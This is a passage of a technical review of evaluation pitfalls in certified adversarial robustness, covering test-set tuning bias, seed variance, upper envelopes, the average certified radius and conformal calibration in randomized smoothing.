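Kaulen and colleagues compared four training methods (IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP) on the same seven-layer network. Each method had 12 to 14 settings to tune, including the learning rate, the training schedule, the size of the perturbations used in training, and the weight given to certified robustness relative to accuracy. They tuned these with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far to propose the next configuration, in three runs of 100 trials per benchmark. They scored the trials with fast but imprecise verifiers, then ran a slower one on the shortlisted configurations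 for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

Each search produces a Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other configuration matches or beats on both clean and certified accuracy. In their main experiments, Kaulen and colleagues tuned directly on the CIFAR-10 test set, a practice they call seemingly common in certified training and clearly problematic. To measure the effect, they repeated the search using a random 20% of the training images as a validation set, then evaluated the resulting networks on the test set.

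At 2/255, the test-tuned front strictly dominated the validation-tuned front for all four methods. Kaulen and colleagues report the same for 8/255 in the main text, but write "almost always" in the appendix. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

The direction of this result was almost guaranteed, because a test-tuned front consists of the networks that scored best on the same images used to compare the two fronts. If both searches had picked from the same trained networks using the same scores, the validation-tuned front could never have come out ahead, however small the bias. The searches trained separate networks, so exceptions were possible, and the harder version seems to have had some. The size of the gap matters more than its direction, but Kaulen and colleagues plot the fronts without tabulating the gap.

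If 300 equally good configurations have a true certified accuracy of 50% and independent errors on 10,000 test images, the best score is expected to exceed the true accuracy by 1.4 points. The excess should be smaller in practice, because the configurations are tested on the same images and some are better than others. A much larger gap would need another cause besides selection.

Some of the gap between the validation-tuned and test-tuned scores may come from a difference in training data. Setting aside 20% of the training images for validation leaves 40,000 instead of 50,000, and Kaulen and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the chosen configurations on all 50,000 before testing them. If they didn't, some of the gap is due to the smaller training set rather than inflation in the test-tuned scores. An experiment could rule this out by training one set of networks on the same 40,000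 images, then selecting from that set once using the validation data and once using the test data.

The experiment supports the claim that tuning on the test set inflates certified accuracy in this field, but it doesn't show that the inflation is substantial. Showing that would require reporting the gaps in percentage points for networks trained on equal amounts of data.

### Lucky training runs

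Training is also random. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training images, so the same configuration gives a somewhat different network with each seed. Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration only once during the search. When they later trained the configurations on the 2/255 fronts with three seeds each, the averages no longer formed a front, because some configurations beat others on both accuracies. Selecting from single runs can therefore put a mediocre configuration on the front and leave out a better one by chance.

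Unlike luck with the test images, luck with the random seed may produce a network that really is better, and a developer who deploys that exact network keeps the benefit. But someone who uses the published training method with a new seed will do worse on average. Testing the network on fresh images would confirm its score, but the score would still make the training method look better than it is. Retraining the winning configuration with several new seeds and reporting the mean would correct this. Kaulen and colleagues consider it infeasible to average over seeds for every trial in the search, but retraining only the winner takes a few extra runs.

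Kaulen and colleagues found a standard deviation between seeds of at most 0.5 points, and they count an improvement over earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points. This threshold is lenient for a winner picked from 300 trials. If seeds alone produced a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of 300 equally good configurations would on average score 1.4 points above the mean. The 1.4 points shouldn't be added to the earlier figure, because differences between seeds measured on a fixed test set already include some luck with the images. Kaulen and colleagues also defend their results by pointing out that no network saw the test images in training, but in the main experiments they used those images to choose the configurations.

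### Test-set reuse in ordinary image classification

If tuning on test images seriously inflated accuracy, the effect should be visible on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because thousands of researchers have used the same test images for years. ImageNet's official test labels are not public, so researchers tune and report on the validation set, and papers on smoothing do the same.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) and ImageNet (10,000 images), following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Existing models were 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet set.

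Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts: overfitting to the old test images, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and sampling error in the new set. Sampling error is at most about 1 point at 95% confidence for 10,000 images, so it can't explain the drop. They compared many models to separate the other two parts. Newer models come from more rounds of tuning on the old images, so if overfitting caused the drop, their advantage over older models should shrink on the new images.

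The better models' lead grew on the new test sets rather than shrinking. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 points for ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model led a standard 110-layer network by 4.9 points on the old images and by 10.3 on the new. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the drop in accuracy. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier report on the CIFAR-10 replication, also concluded that tuning on the test error had not led to overfitting on that dataset.

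This method cannot distinguish overfitting that raised every model's score by the same amount from a difference in difficulty. The comparison is therefore good evidence that overfitting did not change the models' rankings, but weaker evidence that no individual score was a percentage point too high.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning on the test set with a paired experiment. In each run they split a dataset at random into training, validation and test parts, drew 30 random configurations of hyperparameters and seed, and trained a network with each. They then picked one network by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test part. They did this 30 times for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 networks in all.

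The validation-tuned and test-tuned choices come from the same trained networks, so differences in training data can't affect the comparison. The validation and test parts are also the same size, so the two choices should do equally well on new images on average, and the gap between their test scores measures only selection bias. Fregonara and colleagues tested the selected CIFAR-10 networks on the 2,000 new images from the replication, and the validation-tuned networks averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned ones 86.12%.

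The table compares the measured gaps, averaged over the eight architectures, with the excess that the simple arithmetic predicts for 30 equal and independent settings. MNIST-1D is a small synthetic benchmark derived from handwritten digits, and CoLA, MRPC and RTE are language tasks.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Predicted excess (points) | Measured gap (points) | Measured/predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
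| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 26% |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 34% |
| MRPC | about 750 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 47% |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 31% |
| RTE | about 509 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 43% |

The measured bias is between a quarter and a half of the predicted bias. The largest gap for any single architecture was 2.8 points, on RTE, the benchmark with the fewest test examples. On CIFAR-10, tuning on the validation set and tuning on the test set led to the same configuration in nearly half of the runs, so those runs had no inflation. The small number of trials doesn't explain this agreement, because the two choices also matched in 53% of runs on MNIST-1D, with 100 configurations and larger test sets.

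Rankings were even less affected. On three benchmarks the order of the eight architectures was identical under both kinds of tuning, and on the other two a single pair of near-equal neighbours swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues compare their result with a 2019 meta-analysis by Roelofs and colleagues, which also found stable rankings and little overfitting from test-set reuse. Citing Mania and colleagues, they say this is likely because models trained on the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so the effect of shared images applies here too, with a correlation well above zero.

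The paper concludes that researchers can freely tune on the test set as long as they disclose it. Its results support this for a CIFAR-10 classifier and a modest random search. The paper acknowledges that Bayesian optimisation might overfit more than random search because it learns from earlier scores, and that the experiment covers individual searches, not a whole field reusing the same test set for years.

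### Applying this to randomized smoothing

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of test-tuned and validation-tuned smoothed classifiers. The experiment of Kaulen and colleagues applies only by analogy. Their certificates are deterministic, so apart from time limits the verifier gives the same result on an image every time, whereas CERTIFY's result on a borderline image varies with the noise draws. This difference should matter little with 100,000 draws per image. The bigger difference is that developers tune a dozen interacting training settings for deterministic certification, but often just a few noise levels for smoothing.

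There are reasons to expect tuning on the test set to inflate certified accuracy more than the ordinary accuracy that Fregonara and colleagues measured. With 10,000 images, a score of 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points, about twice that of a score of 94%. Two classifiers with 94% accuracy can disagree on at most 12% of images, because each is wrong on only 6%, whereas two with 43% certified accuracy could disagree on up to 86%. Real classifiers will disagree on far fewer, but a slight change in p_A can push the radius below r, so that an image is no longer certified even though both classifiers label it correctly. Most important, certification is slow, so studies commonly use a sample of 500 images, which is closer to the size of RTE's test set than CIFAR-10's.

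If the fractions in the table also hold for randomized smoothing, searching over twenty training settings and scoring them on 500 images would inflate certified accuracy by about 1 to 2 points. Scoring them on 10,000 images would inflate it by 0.2 to 0.5 points. These figures are rough because the fractions come from random searches on other tasks. The true inflation would be higher if certified classifiers agree with each other less than ordinary ones do.

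Researchers who have certified several settings on the same test images and saved the radius for each image could replace this estimate with a measurement, without running a network again. They would split the images randomly into two halves, choose the setting that scores best on the first half, and subtract its score on the second half from its score on the first. The average difference over many splits measures the selection bias for a test set half as large, which is usually somewhat greater than the bias for the full set. With 500 images the individual differences would be noisy, so a precise average would require results from several papers or datasets.

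## When can two certified results be compared?

Even without selection bias, one certified accuracy can exceed another for reasons largely unrelated to the training method. The higher score may come from choosing a different classifier at each radius, using more noise draws, tuning for longer, or giving up more clean accuracy. Two scores are comparable if they refer to the same radius and test images, use the same n and α, and come from methods that had similar amounts of tuning. Even then, they show only which classifier is better at that radius, and the training method that produced the lower score may do better with other settings.

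### The best σ at each radius

Cohen and colleagues summarise their ImageNet results by listing the best σ for each radius. The first entry is 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with σ = 0.25, and the last is 12% at radius 3.0, with σ = 1.00. The table gives the full results, which Salman and colleagues reprint. Its bottom row shows the best score at each radius.

| σ | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 |
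|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Best | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The bottom row is called the upper envelope, and no single classifier achieves it. The only classifier with nonzero certified accuracy at radius 3.0 has a clean accuracy of 44% and a certified accuracy of 38% at radius 0.5, which is 11 points below the envelope. Running all three networks and picking one for each image would not achieve the envelope either, because the ordinary certificate doesn't cover the choice of network.

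Each entry in the envelope is still a result that a real classifier achieved. A developer who knows the target radius before training can use the entry for that radius and ignore the rest. But the row does not describe a single system with 67% clean accuracy and some protection out to radius 3.0.

The envelope also depends on how many settings the researchers tried, because adding a setting can raise the maximum but never lower it. If Cohen and colleagues had trained only at σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.00, the entry at radius 1.0 would fall from 37% to 33%, and the entry at 1.5 from 29% to 26%. Adding a larger σ might have raised the 12% entry at radius 3.0. At radii 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, the best σ is half the radius, so an image needs a p_A of about 0.977. At radius 3.0, the largest σ they tried, 1.00, requires a p_A of 0.9987, whereas σ = 1.50 would require only about 0.977.

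### A larger grid of training settings

Salman and colleagues' adversarial training method, SmoothAdv, has more settings to vary than Cohen and colleagues' method. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues combined three noise levels, four maximum perturbation lengths and two attacks to produce 24 models, while Cohen and colleagues had three. The envelope of certified accuracy for the 24 models was 56% at radius 0.5 and 28% at radius 2.0, compared with 49% and 19% for Cohen and colleagues' three.

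Their detailed CIFAR-10 results show how much of such a lead comes from the size of the grid. The table gives certified accuracy for the best model at each radius. The three middle rows use the same attack, with ten steps and one noise sample.

| Models compared | Number | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, all σ | 4 | 60% | 43% | 23% | 14% | 10% |
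| SmoothAdv, maximum length 0.25, all σ | 4 | 69% | 50% | 27% | 18% | 12% |
| SmoothAdv, maximum length 2.0, all σ | 4 | 52% | 46% | 35% | 26% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv, all σ and maximum lengths | 16 | 69% | 53% | 35% | 26% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv, full grid | 640 | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |

With four models on each side and a maximum length of 0.25, SmoothAdv still leads at every radius, so it doesn't need the larger grid to lead. But its lead at radius 1.0 is 4 points, compared with 15 for the full grid. With a maximum length of 2.0, it leads by 12 points at radius 1.0 and trails by 8 at radius 0.25. The envelope takes the better of these two settings at each radius.

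The extra settings can bring real gains as well as lucky ones. A developer with one target radius can sensibly train against longer perturbations for a larger radius. Some settings also slow training. The 15 points are therefore the gain available to a developer who knows the radius and has a large training budget. Switching to SmoothAdv without tuning it may bring much less.

Salman and colleagues help readers separate these effects by also plotting one representative model for each σ, so each of these curves describes a classifier that someone could deploy. SmoothAdv outperformed the earlier method in these plots too, with some small losses in clean accuracy.

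The baseline's score can also differ between tables in the same paper. At radius 2.0, the summary table by Salman and colleagues lists 7% for the earlier method, while their detailed tables list 10%. The lead over the earlier method is therefore 11 or 8 points, depending on which figure is used.

### Why the average certified radius is a poor substitute

The average certified radius (ACR) avoids the envelope problem by giving each classifier one number. Sun and colleagues argue that classifiers can score well on ACR for the wrong reasons. They surveyed 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing methods from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the base model and claimed a new record, and seven of those based the claim on ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

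Their first argument is a proof that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large ACR. Take a classifier that always returns the most common of K classes. At least 1/K of the test images belong to that class, and on each of them every vote is correct, so the radius reaches the ceiling. The ACR is therefore at least

(σ/K)Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)),

which grows without limit as n increases. To push it above a chosen value M, n must exceed ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). (The printed proof has this fraction upside down.)

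The constant classifier's ACR grows very slowly with the number of draws. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00, it is 0.38 with 100,000 draws, compared with 0.458 for Cohen and colleagues' network, and raising it above 0.5 would take about 24 million draws. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it would be 0.004. The proof therefore doesn't imply that published ACRs are meaningless at ordinary sampling budgets. Raising σ inflates the constant classifier's ACR faster, because the classifier ignores its input and so loses no accuracy to the added noise. At σ = 10 and 100,000 draws, its ACR on CIFAR-10 is 3.8, nearly eight times the best value for Cohen and colleagues' networks. Comparing ACRs only at the same σ prevents this kind of inflation.

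The second argument concerns the weight that ACR gives to easy images. The slope of the radius with respect to p_A is

σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)),

where φ is again the Gaussian density. The slope is 2.5σ at p_A = 0.5, 37σ at 0.99 and about 2,500σ at 0.9999. A small increase in p_A can therefore add 1,000 times as much to the ACR for a very easy image as for one near the threshold. For an image with p_A well below one half, a small improvement adds nothing.

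Sun and colleagues point out that this doesn't make p_A easier to raise on easy images. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 means eliminating nine tenths of the remaining wrong votes. A longer radius on an easy image is also useful, since it protects against larger attacks. But ACR gives every extra unit of radius the same weight wherever it falls, which is hard to defend for a user worried about attacks of length 0.5. Increasing a radius from 1.0 to 1.5 doesn't help that user, while increasing one from 0.4 to 0.5 protects another image.

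### A record ACR from training on easy images

To test whether the preference for easy images explains recent progress, Sun and colleagues made three changes to Cohen and colleagues' training method, which they call Gaussian training.

1. Partway through training, after 60 or 70 of 150 passes through the data, they permanently discarded the images with low p_A. The threshold was 0.5 at σ = 0.25 and 0.4 at the other noise levels. This left 91% of the training set at σ = 0.25, 80% at 0.50 and 58% at 1.00.
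2. They sampled the remaining images more often if their estimated certified radius was larger.
3. For images that the network already classified well under noise, they searched for noise of the same length that would make it fail, and trained on that noise.

The table compares the result on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian training and with CAT-RS, a 2023 method that had the best previous ACR.

| σ | Method | ACR | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
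|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.50 | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | Three changes | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |
| 1.00 | Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 13.1% |
| 1.00 | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 24.9% |
| 1.00 | Three changes | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 25.6% |

The modified method had the highest ACR at all three noise levels, although it discarded up to 42% of the training images. At σ = 0.25 its lead was only 0.564 to 0.562, a gap of about one standard deviation between training runs, but at σ = 1.00 its lead was clear. On ImageNet it recovered 85% to 97% of the gain that earlier methods had made over Gaussian training, but did not set a record. At σ = 0.50 its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9 points below that of Gaussian training, a loss that ACR does not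 reflect.

Discarding hard images alone gave ACRs of 0.515, 0.627 and 0.665 at the three noise levels, well above Gaussian training but below CAT-RS, so it was not enough to set the record. It also did less harm to accuracy than the argument implies. At σ = 0.25, clean accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 81.3% for Gaussian training, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 50.0% to 53.7%. Clean accuracy fell substantially only at σ = 1.00, from 51.5% to 46.8%.

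Other methods shift the emphasis to easy images less explicitly. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly easy images (p_A above 0.5) and hard ones influence the network's weights at σ = 0.50. The average influence of an easy image was 0.45 times that of a hard one in Gaussian training and 4.28 times in CAT-RS. They give the example of a face recognition model with a high ACR that never learns certain difficult faces. They also accept that these methods have made real progress at large radii, as the table shows. So a higher ACR at the same σ is evidence of larger radii for some images, but it doesn't show that the classifier is better at the radius a user needs.

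### More draws can reverse a ranking

A third problem with ACR is that the number of draws can change which of two classifiers scores higher. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a test set divided equally between two classes. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is right on half the images. The other is right on every image, with p_A = 0.9. The table gives their ACRs at σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The last row follows from the same formulas.

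| Draws n | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.906 | 1.265 |

The lead changes twice between 50 and 200 draws. After that the constant classifier stays ahead, because its radius on the images it gets right keeps growing, while the other classifier's radius cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28.

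Changing the number of draws can also reverse which method has the higher certified accuracy at a fixed radius. At σ = 1.00 and radius 0.25, Gaussian training certified 44.1% of CIFAR-10 images with 100,000 draws, and the method with three changes certified 39.4%. With 100 draws at the same α, an image would need 76% of the votes to reach that radius, compared with about 60% at 100,000 draws. Interpolating in the published results gives estimates of about 31% of images meeting the stricter requirement under Gaussian training and 34% under the modified method. Gaussian training's lead of about 5 points becomes a deficit of about 3, although neither network has changed. Under Gaussian training, many images have a p_A just above one half, and these need a large number of draws to certify.

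The failure probability α affects the ceiling much less when n is large. Relaxing α from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.91σ with 100,000 draws, but from 1.50σ to 1.70σ with 100. Even the smaller increase can change a table of results. At σ = 0.25 and 100,000 draws, no image can be certified at radius 0.96 with α = 0.001, but some could be with α = 0.01.

### Reporting the distribution of p_A

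When n and α are the same for every method, Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy over σ at each radius, which is the upper envelope. When budgets vary, they suggest reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with a large number of draws such as 100,000. Here p_A is the probability that the base classifier returns the correct label, so a confidently wrong answer gives a low p_A.

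A reader can use the distribution to calculate certified accuracy for a different number of draws without running the network. For example, a developer with a classifier at σ = 1.00 might want to certify a radius of 0.5 on a small device, using 100 draws and α = 0.01.

1. The radius requires a lower bound of Φ(0.5), or 0.69, on the probability of the correct class.
2. With 100 draws, an image needs a p_A of about 0.81 to reach that bound.
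3. The share of test images with p_A of at least 0.81 is the expected certified accuracy.

For Sun and colleagues' own model, this share is 31.6%, compared with the 36.5% certified with 100,000 draws. The 31.6% is an expected value, because with only 100 draws an image near the requirement passes or fails by chance.

The same distribution gives a strict test for ranking two classifiers at one σ. A classifier is better at every radius and every budget if it has a larger share of images with p_A ≥ p for every p from 0.5 to 1. CAT-RS passes this test against SmoothMix, another training method, at σ = 0.50. Often neither classifier passes, and the choice depends on the radius and the budget. For example, Gaussian training has the largest share for p between 0.5 and about 0.65 at every noise level, while the method with the record ACR at σ = 0.50 has the smallest share for any p below 0.75.

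For fixed σ, n and α, the distribution contains nearly the same information as the usual curve of certified accuracy against radius, and Sun and colleagues show how to convert one into the other. Unlike the curve, the distribution is independent of α and approximately independent of n. However, the radius for a given p_A depends on σ. A p_A of 0.9 means a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 1.28 at σ = 1.00, so comparing classifiers with different noise levels still requires converting back to radii.

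The distribution also doesn't distinguish between the highest values of p_A. An image that gets 100,000 unanimous votes could have a p_A of 0.99995 or exactly 1, and these would give different radii with ten million draws. The distribution doesn't identify the images with low p_A either, so two classifiers with identical distributions could fail on different classes. It is also affected by any luck in the choice of test images, training seed or settings.

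### Baselines that nobody tuned

A comparison can match radius, σ, n and α and still be unfair to the older method if that method's score comes from an old paper whose developers tuned it less. The best evidence on this comes from deterministic certified training, which is based on interval bound propagation (IBP), not from randomized smoothing. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reimplemented the main methods in one code library, trained the same seven-layer network with each, checked every network with the same verifier, and searched systematically for good settings.

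The table shows certified accuracy before and after for three methods. CROWN-IBP tightens the intervals at the network's output. SABR propagates only a small box around a nearly worst-case input, and MTL-IBP mixes the IBP training loss with the loss on attacked images. The attacker may change every colour value by up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 1/255 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

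| Method | CIFAR-10, published | CIFAR-10, retuned | TinyImageNet, published | TinyImageNet, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.11% | 17.93% | 22.14% |
| SABR | 62.84% | 63.61% | 20.46% | 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.41% | 26.09% | 27.73% |

CROWN-IBP, the oldest of the three, gained the most. It gained 4.2 points on TinyImageNet, where it trailed SABR by 2.5 points in the published figures and now leads by 1.2. MTL-IBP is still the best of the three on both datasets, but its lead over CROWN-IBP shrank from 9.3 to 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 8.2 to 5.6 on TinyImageNet.

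At larger perturbations, the newer methods lost most of their advantage. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the best recent methods had led plain IBP by 0.52 percentage points. After retuning, the lead was 0.15 points, or 15 images out of 10,000. All six methods that Mao and colleagues compared certified the same 9,180 images, and none certified another 452, which leaves 368 that some methods certified and others did not. If two methods disagree on 200 of those, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 14 images, so a lead of 15 could easily be chance.

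Tuning doesn't explain all of these changes. Mao and colleagues also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs using averages over a batch of images. They added regularisation to reduce overfitting and used a stronger verifier than some of the original papers did. Not every score improved, and CROWN-IBP's fell from 33.38% to 32.59% on CIFAR-10 when pixel values could change by up to 8/255. The results show that published baselines are often weaker than they need to be, but not how much of the weakness comes from poor settings.

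Mao and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects randomized smoothing, where papers differ in network architecture, training schedule, settings and noise distribution. They recommend a similar benchmark for smoothing but leave it to future work. Until one exists, the size of the effect in smoothing is unknown, and the figures above may not apply to it.

### One point on a trade-off cannot rank two methods

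CROWN-IBP's gain on CIFAR-10 is less clear than its certified accuracy suggests. While certified accuracy rose by 3.1 points, clean accuracy fell from 71.52% to 67.60%. Judging by certified accuracy, the retuned version is better, and judging by clean accuracy the published one is. Both are the same training method. (On TinyImageNet there is no such doubt, because clean accuracy also rose, from 25.62% to 28.44%.)

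Developers can move most training methods along the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy by changing a setting, such as the weight that training gives to certified robustness. A published result is one point on that trade-off, and its position depends on what the developers tried to maximise. Kaulen and colleagues report that Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone, that MTL-IBP's developers tuned for the sum of clean and certified accuracy, and that most papers don't disclose their objective. If two equally good methods were tuned for different objectives, one would still appear better in a comparison of certified accuracy.

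Even if one configuration of method A beats one configuration of method B on both clean and certified accuracy, A may not be the better method overall. At 80% clean accuracy, for example, another configuration of B may have higher certified accuracy than any configuration of A. Checking this requires comparing the two methods' Pareto fronts instead of single configurations.

For most of the deterministic methods they compared, Kaulen and colleagues found configurations that beat published results on both clean and certified accuracy. No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high. They also conclude that recent progress is much smaller than earlier papers suggest, particularly for larger perturbations, which agrees with Mao and colleagues' findings. Kaulen and colleagues ran their main searches on the test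 set, which inflates the scores, but every method had the same number of trials, so the ranking should be affected less.

Giving each method the same number of trials is only one way to equalise tuning effort. A method with more settings needs more trials to tune well, and a method that trains faster could fit more trials into the same computing time. Researchers could equalise computing time instead, which might shift the fronts in favour of the simpler methods.

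The same approach works for randomized smoothing once the radius is fixed. The table uses Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5. Consistency, another training method, rewards stable predictions under noise.

| Method | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0.486 |
| MACER | 78.7% | 55.9% | 0.529 |
| SmoothMix | 77.1% | 56.8% | 0.543 |
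| Three changes | 76.6% | 59.3% | 0.564 |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 58.8% | 0.562 |
| Consistency | 75.8% | 57.5% | 0.547 |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 57.0% | 0.544 |

The first four rows form a Pareto front. A developer who needs 80% clean accuracy has to use Gaussian training, which has the lowest ACR in the table. One who needs 78% would choose MACER. The method with three changes beats the last three on both accuracies.

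The table still includes only one configuration of each method, so it ranks seven networks rather than seven methods. In Salman and colleagues' ten-step runs at σ = 0.25, changing only the maximum perturbation length from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered SmoothAdv's clean accuracy from 75% to 53% and its certified accuracy from 53% to 46%. A competing paper that used the second configuration as a baseline would make SmoothAdv look far worse than it is. Even a well-chosen configuration shows only one of the trade-offs that SmoothAdv offers.

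## What if the guarantee itself depends on the calibration data?

When all inputs share one σ, the radius theorem holds whatever data the developer used to choose σ. Some newer guarantees hold only if the calibration data are representative. This can work when the data describe ordinary inputs, because statistics can then bound the error. It works much less well when the data describe attacks, because attackers can change their methods after calibration.

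### Controlling an average error with held-out inputs

Suppose a quick test gives each input a score between 0 and 1 and approves the input if the score exceeds a threshold λ. The developer wants the test to wrongly approve at most 5% of future inputs. A slow, reliable check has shown which of 99 held-out inputs the test should not approve.

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, picks the lowest λ for which

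(F(λ) + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ τ.

Here m is the number of calibration inputs, F(λ) is how many of them the test falsely approves at threshold λ, and τ is the tolerated rate. The table gives invented counts for the 99 inputs.

| Threshold λ | Approved | Falsely approved, F | (F + 1)/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 | 14 | 15% |
| 0.6 | 72 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 64 | 6 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 53 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 31 | 1 | 2% |

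The developer picks 0.8, the lowest of these thresholds that meets the 5% limit. The formula adds 1 to count the next input as a mistake, because its result is not yet known.

The proof relies on the inputs being exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Suppose the developer could also see the result for the next input, and chose the lowest threshold with at most 5 false approvals among all 100 inputs. Each input is equally likely to be the one that arrived last, so the chance that the last one is a false approval would be at most 5%. The real formula counts that unseen input as a false approval, so its threshold is at least as high. Raising the threshold can only remove approvals, so the 5% bound still holds.

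The formula also sets a minimum sample size. Even with no false approvals, (0 + 1)/(m + 1) is at most 5% only if m is at least 19. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 calibration inputs.

### Choosing among several settings

Conformal risk control allows a search over λ on a single set of inputs because raising λ never adds an approval. It doesn't cover a choice among settings that lack this order. If a developer calibrates λ at eight noise levels on the same inputs and keeps the noise level with the most approvals, selection bias can arise again, because the chosen level may have a low threshold due to an unusually small number of false approvals on those inputs.

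*Learn then Test*, a framework also due to Angelopoulos and colleagues, handles this case with hypothesis tests.

1. List K settings, each a noise level with a threshold, before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, count the false approvals and compute the chance of a count that low if the true rate were exactly τ.
3. Accept every setting for which this chance is at most δ/K.
4. Deploy any accepted setting, chosen by any criterion, or none if no setting passes.

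If δ is divided equally among the settings tested, the union bound implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted setting has a true false-approval rate of at most τ. With 500 calibration inputs and τ and δ both 5%, a setting tested alone passes with up to 16 false approvals, while one of eight passes with up to 13. Developers can avoid dividing δ by fixing the order of the settings in advance, testing each at the full δ and stopping at the first failure.

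Conformal risk control would allow 24 false approvals in the same sample. It allows more because it limits only the average rate over many possible calibration sets, so the rate for one developer's calibration set may be above 5%. *Learn then Test* limits the chance of that to δ, but it needs independent draws, a slightly stronger assumption than exchangeability.

### A cheap test in place of the full certificate

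*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applies conformal risk control to randomized smoothing. Its method, ProxC, replaces the full certificate with a test on one noisy copy of the input. The test approves the prediction if the base classifier's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold λ. A false approval occurs when the test approves a prediction that an attack has changed.

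Calibration uses a few hundred held-out images, which need no labels.

1. Run the full certificate on each image at the target radius r, and note which images fail.
2. Add noise once to each image and record the score for the predicted class.
3. Choose the lowest λ at which the failed images pass the test rarely enough, using the formula above with a stricter limit than τ.

Only the failed images count because an attack within radius r cannot change the prediction on the others. The limit has to be stricter because the calibration images are clean and a deployed image may not be. If the test approves a clean image with probability p, an attacker can raise that probability to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), by the same worst-case argument as in the radius theorem. ProxC therefore calibrates to

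Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − r/σ).

For τ = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7%. Controlling the average of p over images is enough, because the attacker's limit is a concave function of p. The average of the raised probabilities therefore cannot exceed the limit for the average p, and that limit is 5% when the average p is 2.7%.

The table gives the results on ImageNet with a 50-layer network at these settings. Full smoothing used 50 noisy copies to pick the label and 1,950 to certify it.

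| Method | Approved | Approved and correct | Model runs to certify | Model runs in total | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full smoothing | 70.06% | 56.08% | 1,950 | 2,000 | pointwise |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 48.53% | 1 | 51 | marginal |
| ProxC, then full smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | – | 779 | 829 | marginal |

The reduction from 1,950 runs to one leaves out the 50 runs still needed for the label. When those are counted, ProxC reduces the number of runs by a factor of 39. Zargarbashi and colleagues also list verifiers that analyse the network's structure and, like ProxC, need a single run. The best of these certifies 41.2% of images correctly at this radius, compared with ProxC's 48.53%, but its guarantee is pointwise and it was built for a different network.

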